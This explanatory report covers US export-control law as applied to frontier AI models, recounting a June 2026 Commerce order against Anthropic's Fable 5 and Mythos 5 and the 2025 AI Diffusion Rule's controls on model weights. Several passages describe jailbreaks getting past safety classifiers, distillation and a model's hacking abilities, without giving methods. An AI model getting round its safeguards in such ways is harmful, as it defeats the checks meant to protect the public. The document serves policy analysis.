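# Export controls on frontier AI models: their legal basis and the case for risk-based rules

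## What export controls are and what it means to export an AI model

Export controls are laws that limit which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave a country, where they may go and who may receive them. Governments have long applied them to weapons, and to machinery, chemicals and electronics with military uses. They have recently begun applying them to frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models at a given time. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) called this the first enforcement of export controls against access to an AI model.

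Export law began with physical goods shipped abroad. An AI model can serve users abroad while staying entirely on a server in Virginia, and most legal disputes over AI exports are about this difference.

### Why states control dual-use exports

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* (2018), defines a dual-use item as one with both civilian applications and military, terrorism, weapons-of-mass-destruction or law-enforcement ones. For example, a machine tool that cuts car parts may also cut missile parts. Exporting the tool freely may arm a rival, but banning its export also ends sales to foreign carmakers. Governments usually compromise by requiring the exporter to apply for a license, so that officials can review the particular sale first.

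The modern US export control system dates from 1940, according to the Congressional Research Service report *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021). Congress first let the President restrict exports of military equipment, then added civilian goods after the country entered the Second World War. The early postwar controls had mainly economic aims, because foreign demand for scarce American goods was raising prices at home. In the Export Control Act of 1949, Congress adapted these powers to the Cold War, naming foreign policy and national security as grounds for using them.

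Also in 1949, the United States and its main European allies formed a committee, COCOM, to coordinate their restrictions on the Soviet bloc. They coordinated because a control that one country applies alone may just send the buyer to a seller in another country. Lawmakers call this problem foreign availability, and since 1969 Congress has told the government to consider it before restricting a good. Congress repeated the point in ECRA, which describes unilateral controls on items widely available from foreign sources as "generally less effective". COCOM dissolved in 1994. Members of its looser successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, agree on lists of sensitive items but cannot block one another's sales.

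For much of this history the statutes had expiry dates, and Congress often let them lapse. Presidents then kept the controls in force under emergency powers, including for most of the period from 1994 to 2018. ECRA has no expiry date.

### How the US system runs

The legal authority for export controls comes from ECRA, which directs the President to control the export of items under US jurisdiction and their later movement abroad. It also covers what US persons do anywhere in the world in connection with a short list of dangers, including nuclear explosives, missiles, and chemical or biological weapons. In 2018 the last entry on that list was foreign military intelligence services. Congress has since widened the entry to "foreign military, security, or intelligence services", according to the later text on govinfo, the government's publishing site.

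Under the statute's policy limits, the government is also to use export controls only after fully considering their effect on the US economy, and only to the extent necessary for national security or foreign policy. It has to keep evaluating whether the controls harm American leadership in science and technology. The system must be "transparent, predictable, and timely", and also flexible enough to meet new threats. Congress did not rank those last two aims, and they conflict whenever a technology changes faster than the government can write rules.

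The detailed rules are in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and administers. Separately, the State Department licenses munitions exports, and the Treasury runs economic sanctions.

The EAR cover nearly everything located in the United States, nearly all US-origin items anywhere in the world, and some foreign-made items that contain US content or were made with US technology or software. Items covered by the EAR do not always need a license to be exported, and most exports need none. Whether a license is needed depends mainly on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Introduction to Commerce Department Export Controls*, an archived guide for beginners.

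List-based controls depend on the item and its destination. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a Commerce Control List, in which every entry has a five-character code, the Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The guide's example is a polygraph, or lie detector, with the code 3A981. The 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment. Under the numbering scheme in BIS's *Part 738*, the chapter of the EAR on the list, the range 980 to 989 includes items that the government controls for reasons of crime control. The exporter then checks a chart of countries for an X in the column for that reason. Honduras has one, so a polygraph going there needs a license. Iceland has none, so a polygraph going there normally does not. The other columns work the same way. In the version current in March 2026, China had an X in twelve of the sixteen columns, Iceland in four and Australia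 in one.

End-use and end-user controls depend instead on who is buying and what for. Ordinary office furniture, for example, is not on any control list. It falls into the residual class that BIS calls EAR99, and a company can ship it to a hospital in most countries without a license. The same furniture may need a license if the customer makes missiles for a hostile state. BIS also publishes an Entity List of people and organizations that it reasonably believes are involved, or pose a significant risk of becoming involved, in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. Shipments to them may need a license even when the goods are harmless.

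An exporter can use a polygraph's technical specifications to check whether it is on the control list, but whether an end-use control applies depends on what the exporter knows about the customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines knowledge to include awareness of a high probability, which officials may infer from a seller's willful avoidance of the facts. That standard suits a firm with forty industrial customers better than an AI provider with millions of users it has never met. BIS can also tell a company directly that it needs a license, in what lawyers call an is-informed letter. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

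When a company applies for a license, Commerce decides, but the Departments of State, Defense and Energy may review the application and have 30 days to recommend approval or denial. Disagreements go through up to three levels of interagency committee and can reach the President. Fergusson and colleagues put the maximum criminal penalty for an individual who breaks the rules at $1 million and 20 years in prison for each violation, with civil fines of $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater.

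### The acts that count as exports

The EAR apply to "items", meaning commodities, software and technology. Technology means information necessary to develop, produce, use or repair an item. This information can take any form, including a conversation, so an export does not require shipping a physical object. The definitions below come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, which covers the scope of the EAR. The examples use model weights, which are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and the model's source code.

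| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Export | Sending an item out of the United States, in any manner | A California developer copies its model's weights to a data center in Germany |
| Reexport | Sending an item subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another | The German data center copies the weights to Brazil |
| In-country transfer | A change of end user or end use within one foreign country | The German company hands its copy to another German company |
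| Deemed export | Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States | The developer shows its unpublished training code to a visiting engineer from India |

These acts are legal in themselves and need a license only if a control applies to the item, destination, user or use.

The deemed export is the least intuitive of them, since nothing leaves the country. The rule exists because people can carry what they learn to other countries. It applies to a "release", which happens when a foreign person inspects something in a way that reveals technology or source code, or receives either in a spoken or written exchange. The EAR treat the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A release to an engineer who was born in Iran and later became a Canadian citizen therefore counts as an export to Canada, and the employer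 needs a license only if it would need one to send the same information there. BIS reviewed 1,320 applications for deemed exports in 2019, about 4 percent of all license applications. Some 44 percent of the deemed export applications concerned Chinese nationals.

A foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a member of certain protected groups, such as refugees. The term also includes foreign governments and companies that are neither incorporated nor organized to do business in the United States. The EAR uses "foreign national" to mean the same thing. Because the definition depends on immigration status as well as citizenship, a Chinese citizen with a green card who works at an AI company in San Francisco is not a foreign person, but a British colleague on a temporary work visa is. Citizenship makes no difference to an ordinary export, so emailing design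 files from the United States to an American in Paris still counts as one.

The deemed-export rule covers source code, the form that programmers write and read, but not object code, the form that a machine executes. A company that stores unclassified software or technology abroad with end-to-end encryption has not exported it, so long as the encryption meets federal standards and the company does not deliberately store the files in a country under a US arms embargo. But if sending someone the software would require a license, so does sending them the key or other means of decrypting it, when the sender knows that an unlicensed release will follow.

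### What could cross a border when someone abroad uses a model

Most people use frontier models as hosted models, which stay on the provider's servers while users send prompts and receive answers. If a person in Jakarta uses a frontier model, what reaches Indonesia might be the model's weights, the source code and know-how behind it, access to the running model, or only the answers, depending on the arrangement.

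Weights are the closest to an ordinary export item, because a copy of the weights is a working copy of the model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, alter it and pass it on, and the developer cannot recall it. Rozenshtein considers weights the cleanest fit for export control law, but he points out that controlling them would do little about ordinary users, who never receive them. Such a control would mainly affect the developer's own employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents, including some of the researchers best able to fix a dangerous model. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, pose a different problem because the EAR exclude published information and software.

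Regulators are used to dealing with source code and training know-how, because the EAR define "technology" as information needed to develop or produce an item. Someone who learns how a company trains its models still needs data, chips and money to build one. But an engineer can carry the knowledge abroad without copying a file, and the deemed-export rule exists for this situation. Here too, the EAR exclude information that is already public, the results of fundamental research, and the content of university catalog courses.

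Access to a hosted model looks more like a service than a shipment, because the user uses the model without holding any part of it and the provider can end access at any time. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* recounts that BIS has classed cloud computing as a service outside the EAR. It remains unsettled whether access to a frontier model is nonetheless a release of technology.

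A model's answers to users abroad do leave the country, so whether the EAR covers them depends on their content. Information that does not meet the EAR's definition of technology is not subject to the regulations. This excludes recipes, translated contracts and nearly everything else people ask for. An answer containing the information needed to develop controlled equipment might meet the definition, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

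In practice these categories overlap. Distillation means training one model on another's answers to copy some of its abilities. A foreign company that can put enough questions to a hosted model may therefore gain part of what the weights would have given it, without ever obtaining them. A jailbreak gets a model to give answers that its safeguards are meant to block. If jailbreaks work, a provider cannot offer access to the model and guarantee that users won't get dangerous answers. Both techniques give a government whose actual concern is the weights, or a small class of answers, a reason to restrict access as a whole. Such a restriction affects every foreign user, most of whom want nothing dangerous, and it relies on access, the category that least resembles the exports the EAR describe.

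## The June 2026 order restricting Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The United States restricted Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released them. The Commerce Department relaxed the order on June 26 and withdrew it on June 30. Most public knowledge of the episode comes from letters that reporters obtained, Anthropic's posts, and officials and company sources who spoke anonymously. Several facts are still in dispute.

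### The release

Anthropic had offered a preview of Mythos to a small group of companies in April through Project Glasswing. The model could find unknown flaws in software and chain them into working attacks, and Anthropic wanted companies with important systems to patch theirs before attackers found them. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the program began with 12 partners, then added about 40 more US software companies. Anthropic later sent officials a list of 111 further organizations, many of them overseas, and the administration approved it.

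On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to trusted Glasswing partners for defensive work. Fable 5 went to the public with much stronger safeguards (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The most important safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look like hacking. Anthropic set them to block many probably harmless requests too, so that a user who got slightly past them would still be some way from anything dangerous.

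Before the launch, Anthropic's own teams, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic still expected people to find some jailbreaks and considered narrower ones unavoidable for any developer.

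It is unclear whether the government had cleared the release. A person close to the company told Reuters that officials had tested and approved Fable 5, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said only that the company had given notice several times and the government had not objected. No formal procedure existed to settle the matter. President Trump had signed an executive order on June 2 that called for a process to assess models' cyber capabilities, but agencies had until August to set it up. Even so, officials had told Anthropic that this release would be the order's first test case, according to several sources in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

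### The events of June 11 and 12

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards in the days after the release and told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos, and he did so the same day. Herrera and Nolan attribute this account to two sources familiar with Amazon, who added that Jassy was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models, not just Anthropic's. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios.

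A source at Anthropic said officials told the company at 1 p.m. on Friday that it had 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat. The officials gave no further details, according to the source. Calls between the two sides continued through the afternoon. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. both models were offline.

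The Amazon report explains the timing of the order better than the order as a whole. The National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out, according to Washington Post reporting cited by Herrera and Nolan. In July testimony reported by S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to another part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models. He also confirmed that the order had not gone through interagency review and said that such letters do not require it.

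### What the letter required

Lutnick told Anthropic to obtain an individual license before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quoted this wording from the copy Bloomberg saw. The requirement included deemed exports, so it covered foreign engineers at Anthropic's offices in the United States. Some early reports, such as Albergotti (2026), *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, said that only US citizens could have access. The letter's restriction was slightly narrower because it did not cover permanent residents.

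Anthropic could apply for licenses through BIS's ordinary online portal. The requirement would last until BIS sent another letter revising or rescinding it, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*. Lutnick warned of "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply.

The letter took the form of an is-informed letter and rested on two legal provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown set out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026):

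- Section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, which authorizes interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before.
- Section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence user, or serve a military-intelligence purpose, in certain countries. China and Russia are among them.

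The danger Lutnick named was therefore diversion, the possibility that military-intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could end up using the models. The Harvard Law Review essay noted that he did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible, and Bloomberg found no facts in the letter showing why the restrictions were necessary. The letter also covered people far outside that concern, such as a nurse in Ottawa. Mayer Brown considered Mythos's reported hacking abilities a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but knew of no precedent for using that worry to require a license for every foreign person in the world. Lawyers also dispute whether the two provisions support such an order, and whether giving someone access to a model is an export.

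### Why Anthropic shut the models off for everyone

The letter left Americans in the United States free to use both models, but Anthropic disabled them for all customers that evening. Its older models stayed available. The order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

Officials may have intended this result. On a call that evening, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Lutnick that the order meant the company could not have the model out, and Lutnick answered, "That's the point." The Wall Street Journal reported the exchange, citing people familiar with the call, and the blogger thezvi quoted it in *The Once And Future Fable #3*. Officials had also earlier asked Anthropic to take the models down rather than screen out foreigners, which suggests the same intent. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's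 most powerful AI* (2026) reports that an official said the models had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. Until then, a jailbreak would be dangerous in an American's hands too. On this reading, officials used the nationality rule as a legal means of recalling the models.

### The two accounts of the trigger

Both sides accept that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do something its safeguards should have blocked. They disagree about how much this mattered and how Anthropic responded.

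Administration officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full hacking abilities. A White House official said that the National Security Agency had looked at Amazon's findings, and that Bessent and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, felt they had "proof" (*Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic*, 2026).

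Anthropic gave a much milder description. On June 12 it said it had reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a bypass. It had received only verbal evidence from the government. By June 30 it had tested other models and found that three less capable ones, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case, which the June 12 statement had not mentioned, Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could demonstrate the same exploit.

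These comparisons are the most specific evidence that either side has offered, although Anthropic was testing its own product and had a lot of money at stake. Some outside evidence supports them. The security executive Katie Moussouris, to whom Anthropic had given the Amazon report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, though most of them had presumably not read the report. Anthropic also said that government researchers at CAISI had tested both the old safeguards, whose failure had prompted the order, and the new ones, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

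Still, the comparisons do not fully answer the officials' concern. Anthropic was measuring marginal risk, the harm a model makes possible beyond what people could already do with other tools. By that measure, a jailbreak that yields only what GPT-5.5 gives freely is close to harmless. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. On this view, the danger is the ability behind the safeguards, and any way through them is alarming even if the first people to use it found only easy flaws. The two sides disagree about whether the same method could have reached the abilities that only Mythos has. Anthropic said it exposed none of them, while officials said it opened up all of them. The officials who spoke to reporters did not describe a test that showed this.

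Accounts of the conversations on June 12 also conflict:

| Disputed point | Officials | Anthropic or people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| When the talks began | Officials spent hours from early Friday trying to get the model pulled (Axios) | The government called at 1 p.m. with a 90-minute deadline (Axios) |
| Whether Amodei was available | The company said he was at a wellness retreat and out of reach (Fox Business) | There was no retreat, and executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes (Fox Business) |
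| Whether Anthropic refused to act | Amodei said the jailbreak was not a serious risk and refused to fix it (Albergotti) | The company received no details and never refused to fix anything (Fox Business) |

The claim of a refusal came from David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump. He wrote on X the next day that officials had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and had reluctantly imposed the controls when Amodei would do neither. Another senior official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", as quoted by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

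The two versions may be closer than they sound. According to the White House and administration officials in *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic*, Amodei asked for more time and information and made no commitment to pull the model. Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". An official who thought he already had proof could reasonably call Amodei's response a refusal, while a company that had not yet seen the evidence could reasonably disagree.

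Anthropic and the administration also distrusted each other before June. Anthropic had declined to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The administration had responded by designating the company a supply chain risk, which Anthropic was challenging in court. Sacks denied that the earlier dispute had influenced the order.

On June 13 Albergotti reported, citing one anonymous source familiar with the matter, that the White House had acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. The source did not identify the group or explain how it gained access. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the White House had not raised Chinese access in its conversations about the jailbreak and the export controls.

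Later reporting supports a more modest version of the claim. Officials had worried about a South Korean telecommunications company on Anthropic's list of Mythos users, which they suspected of having ties to China. The Washington Post reported that the company was one of about 50 organizations Anthropic had added after the administration approved the list of 111. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the government had asked Anthropic several weeks earlier to cut off a global telecommunications company, and that Anthropic had quickly done so. Other news accounts named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China. A customer with suspected ties to China is a much weaker finding than a Chinese group gaining access to the model, but it could help explain why officials chose a legal provision about diversion to foreign intelligence services when their public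 complaints were about a jailbreak.

### How the order was lifted

Anthropic's senior technical staff reached Washington by Sunday, June 14, and met Commerce Department officials the next day. By Tuesday the talks had ended with the controls still in place. In a June 18 letter to Lutnick, four members of Congress asked for the factual basis of the order and the criteria for ending it, and requested a reply by June 26. Rep. Liccardo's office published the letter as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026).

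In a second letter to Anthropic on June 26, Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were now in place for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, and he removed the license requirement for organizations listed in an annex. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that these were more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. The exemption also covered foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*.

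The second letter did not ease the restrictions on Fable 5, so access to Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned first. Anthropic's foreign staff regained Mythos 5 while the license requirement for Fable 5 still applied to them. This sequence makes sense if officials trusted a short list of known users more than they trusted safeguards on a model open to the public. It is harder to reconcile with the original claim of diversion risk, which had been the same for both models and for all foreigners.

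Four days later Lutnick withdrew the remaining restrictions. He wrote on X that BIS had evaluated the diversion risks "now presented" by the two models and that neither needed a license any longer. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported the statement and noted that it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

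The known technical change is a new classifier, which Anthropic trained in consultation with the government. Anthropic said the classifier blocks the method in the Amazon report in more than 99 percent of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and Fable 5 then passes them to the older Opus 4.8. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1. By then, Mythos 5 had returned only to a set of US organizations. No license requirement remained, but Anthropic was still working with the government to restore the model to its other partners.

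Anthropic also made promises about its conduct. Lutnick listed three in his letter of June 30, which Reuters saw and the German broadcaster DW summarized. The company would look for and address security risks proactively, cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic published a longer list the same day in *Redeploying Fable 5*:

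- For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it will give government partners early access to the model and its safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release.
- It will investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly, notify officials, and share the new safeguards it builds in response.
- It will set up teams for joint security research and provide a significant amount of computing power for government testing.
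- It will work with the government and other developers toward a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Anthropic has also begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. The first criterion concerns the point on which the two sides had failed to address each other's arguments in June. A jailbreak that gave users only what weaker models already offered would score low on that criterion.

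While the June 12 letter covered two named models, the commitments Anthropic made in response extend to models it has not yet built. Anthropic calls the future industry standard voluntary, but Lutnick wrote that Commerce could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or if the company failed to keep its commitments. In a September 2 interview, he said the administration now trusted Anthropic because "they've done what we asked," according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026).

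## Putting model weights on a control list

The most conventional way to control an AI model is to treat its weights as an item and add them to the Commerce Control List, which also covers items such as machine tools and polygraphs. The United States has done this once. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It mainly concerned exports of AI chips, but it also created a list entry for model weights, ECCN 4E091. The Trump administration abandoned the rule on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply.

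BIS chose weights because they are the hardest part of a model to replace. A model's architecture and supporting code are often public, and when they aren't, reverse-engineering them is easier than training the weights. Without trained weights, they produce only meaningless output. Someone who holds the weights can also remove a model's safeguards more easily than an ordinary user can get around them, and nobody can recall a leaked copy.

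The Diffusion Rule placed no new restrictions on using a model through an app or a programming interface. BIS expected foreign customers to keep using the most advanced American models this way while the weights stayed in secure data centers. The June 2026 order restricted this kind of access.

### The entry and its threshold

In the code 4E091, the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. The entry covered the parameters, or weights, of any AI model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, except open-weight models and some closed ones. The operation count included calculations in the initial training and any later training, such as fine-tuning, but not the collection and preparation of data.

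BIS called the number of operations used to train a model "a reasonable proxy" for its performance. Models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations were already stored around the world and available from foreign suppliers, so BIS thought controlling them would achieve nothing. Government experts expected the next generation, trained with about 10²⁶ operations, to make it significantly easier to carry out activities that threaten national security.

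A technical note to the entry shows how to estimate the number. When a model processes one piece of training data, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes another four. The total is therefore:

operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the word fragments into which developers split text. The table applies the formula to four hypothetical models.

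| Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Operations | At or above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 billion | 20 trillion | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | No |
| 200 billion | 84 trillion | 1.01 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| 50 billion, out of 1 trillion in total | 20 trillion | 6 × 10²⁴ | No |

The last row shows a common design in which only some of a model's parameters are used for each token. The rest add no computation, so a model with a trillion parameters may fall far below the threshold.

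Another note covered training data generated by other AI models. Without this note, a developer could have used most of its computing power on one model, trained a second on the first model's answers, and counted only the second model's operations. The note applied when more than 10 percent of the training operations used unpublished data from a single model. The developer then had to add the operations used to generate that data and, if the generating model's weights were also unpublished, the operations used to train that model.

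Suppose a developer trains a model with 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations and uses a fifth of them to train on answers from a private model that itself took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Together, the two training runs total at least 1.14 × 10²⁶ operations, so the smaller model is over the threshold.

### Who needed a license

Exporting, reexporting or transferring controlled weights required a license for every destination in the world. BIS argued that there was some risk of theft or diversion even in allied countries, and that a worldwide requirement would let it set security conditions everywhere. It then created an exception, License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization, for companies from 18 places besides the United States:

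- Ten members of the European Union: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden.
- Eight others: Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Taiwan and the United Kingdom.

A company's treatment depended on where it, or its ultimate parent, had its headquarters. A company from a listed country could also store weights elsewhere under the exception, though not in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. Companies from unlisted countries would face a presumption of denial, meaning that officials would normally refuse them a license.

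| Who would receive the weights | Result |
|---|---|
| A French company's data center in France | No license, if the site met the security conditions |
| A French company's data center in Brazil | No license, if the site met the security conditions |
| A Brazilian company's data center in Brazil or France | License required, presumption of denial |
| A Chinese company's data center anywhere | License required, presumption of denial |
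| An Indian engineer on the permanent staff of a US developer in California | No license |

The last row comes from the deemed-export rule's exemption for permanent, regular employees of companies based in the United States or a listed country. Without it, American developers would have needed licenses for some of the people building their models. Lutnick's letter of June 12, 2026 had no such exemption.

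The regulatory text, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, set demanding security conditions. Outside assessors had to certify each data center every year against a federal standard for sensitive government data. Server areas could not have windows. The weights had to be on devices that no other organization used, and the operator had to limit how fast information could leave through every connection to them. A connection fast enough for someone to extract the weights within six months could offer only a narrow, closely reviewed interface. The operator also had to vet staff and exclude anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of an arms-embargoed country.

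The entry also affected the rule's chip controls. Companies that received chips under the exception had to certify that they would not rent customers based outside the listed countries enough computing power to train a 4E091 model. BIS warned American cloud providers that they could be liable for helping to break the law if they trained such a model for the US subsidiary of a company from an unlisted country and the subsidiary then sent the weights to its parent.

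### Models trained abroad

Developers could easily have avoided a control limited to American weights by training their models elsewhere. BIS dealt with this through a foreign-direct-product rule, which extends the EAR to certain goods made abroad with US technology. Under the traditional version, a foreign factory's output may be subject to US rules if the factory's machinery is. BIS treated a data center as the factory, its advanced chips as the machinery, and the trained weights as the product.

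The rule therefore covered a model that a French company trained in Paris if the company used chips on the US control list and the training took more than 10²⁶ operations. BIS believed that no one could train at that scale without such chips, and it had found that many foreign developers were using chips made with US technology. A covered model remained covered even after further training on other chips.

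Covered weights did not always need a license. The French company could use the same exception as an American one, so it could send its weights to its own secure data center in Germany. But it would have needed a US license to give them to a Brazilian customer, even though the model and both companies were foreign. The United States was claiming broad authority over other countries' products, and that claim depended entirely on its control of the chip supply.

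### Technology, software and published weights

The EAR do not state whether model weights are technology or software. BIS placed them under technology in a document that also described AI models as "software programs that comprise a series of mathematical operations".

There is a reasonable case for calling weights technology. Technology includes information necessary to use an item, and nobody can use a trained model without its weights. Weights are also numbers that a separate program reads, not instructions, so they fit poorly with the EAR's definition of software as a collection of programs. But technology usually means knowledge that helps a person make or operate something, such as a blueprint or a manual, and nobody learns how to build or run a model by reading its weights. The EAR's definition of technology does mention "models", but as Mayer Brown points out, the word has been there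 since at least 1996 and had nothing to do with AI models of this kind.

Whether weights count as technology or object code matters inside the United States, because the deemed-export rule does not cover object code. If weights were object code, an American developer could give them to a foreign engineer in California without that counting as an export, but if they were technology, the developer would need a license whenever sending them to the engineer's country would require one. BIS seems to have considered the rule applicable to weights, since it would otherwise have had little reason to write its exemption for employees.

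Whichever label is right, the EAR do not cover weights that anyone may download. Under Section 734.7, technology and software count as published once the public can obtain them without restrictions on sharing them further, for example from a library or an open website. Published material is not subject to the EAR, so a list entry cannot control it. National Law Review gives this as the reason 4E091 did not control open-weight models. Weights that a company shares only with customers who promise to keep them private would not count as published.

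As a result, a developer needed a license to send a controlled model to one company in Brazil but could post the same weights online for the whole world. BIS also defended this as a policy choice. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for now. For example, small research groups used them to study safety, and small companies had built many of the best translation tools on them. BIS promised to keep watching the risks. The practical effect of open weights on export controls depends on how capable the open models are, and their capabilities have changed since then.

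### The exclusions for modified and weaker models

People often download an open model and train it further for their own purposes. If they keep the result private, it is no longer published, and the combined training might exceed 10²⁶ operations. The entry excluded such a model unless the additional training exceeded both of two limits:

- 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations. (BIS's explanation of the rule gave this figure as 2 × 10²⁵, but the entry itself was the binding text.)
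- A quarter of the operations needed to match the best open model.

For instance, if matching the best open model took 2 × 10²⁶ operations, a company could add up to 5 × 10²⁵ operations of its own. Closed models had no such allowance. A controlled closed model stayed controlled after fine-tuning, and one just below the threshold could become controlled.

The entry also excluded closed models that were less capable than the best open one, since an adversary would have no reason to steal a model when it could download a better one. The threshold could therefore rise as open models improved. Officials would identify the most capable open model using a combination of common benchmarks, then estimate how many operations a developer would need to match it with the most efficient published methods. A closed model trained with fewer operations than that was exempt, even if it had passed 10²⁶. To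 give companies some certainty, the threshold was not supposed to fall as methods improved. Developers could rely on guidance from BIS or on technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or ask BIS to classify a particular model.

This exclusion compared the models' training operations, not their abilities. Suppose matching the best open model would take 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and an American company uses better, secret methods to train a superior model with 2.5 × 10²⁶. The company's model would be exempt, even though an adversary would want to steal it. BIS knew that companies had such methods, and noted that proprietary advances let closed developers get more from the same computing power.

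### Why training compute has become a weaker measure

The research behind the threshold found that performance rises with computing power when the model's architecture stays fixed. But developers continually find designs, data and training methods that give the same ability with fewer operations, so a model trained today with fewer than 10²⁶ operations may be more capable than one that exceeded the threshold in 2025. A fixed threshold therefore gradually misses more of the models it was meant to cover.

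A second problem is that the entry counted only the computing power used in training. Developers now also improve answers by having a model work through a problem at length before it responds, which takes a lot of computing power at the time of use. Two models with the same training total can therefore differ greatly in ability, depending on how well they reason and how long they run.

Distillation also weakens the measure, despite the note on data from other models. If the answers used for training came from an open-weight model, the developer had to count the operations spent generating them but not those spent training that model. If someone had already published the answers, the developer did not have to count either. A company could gain abilities that had taken far more computing power to develop than it had to count.

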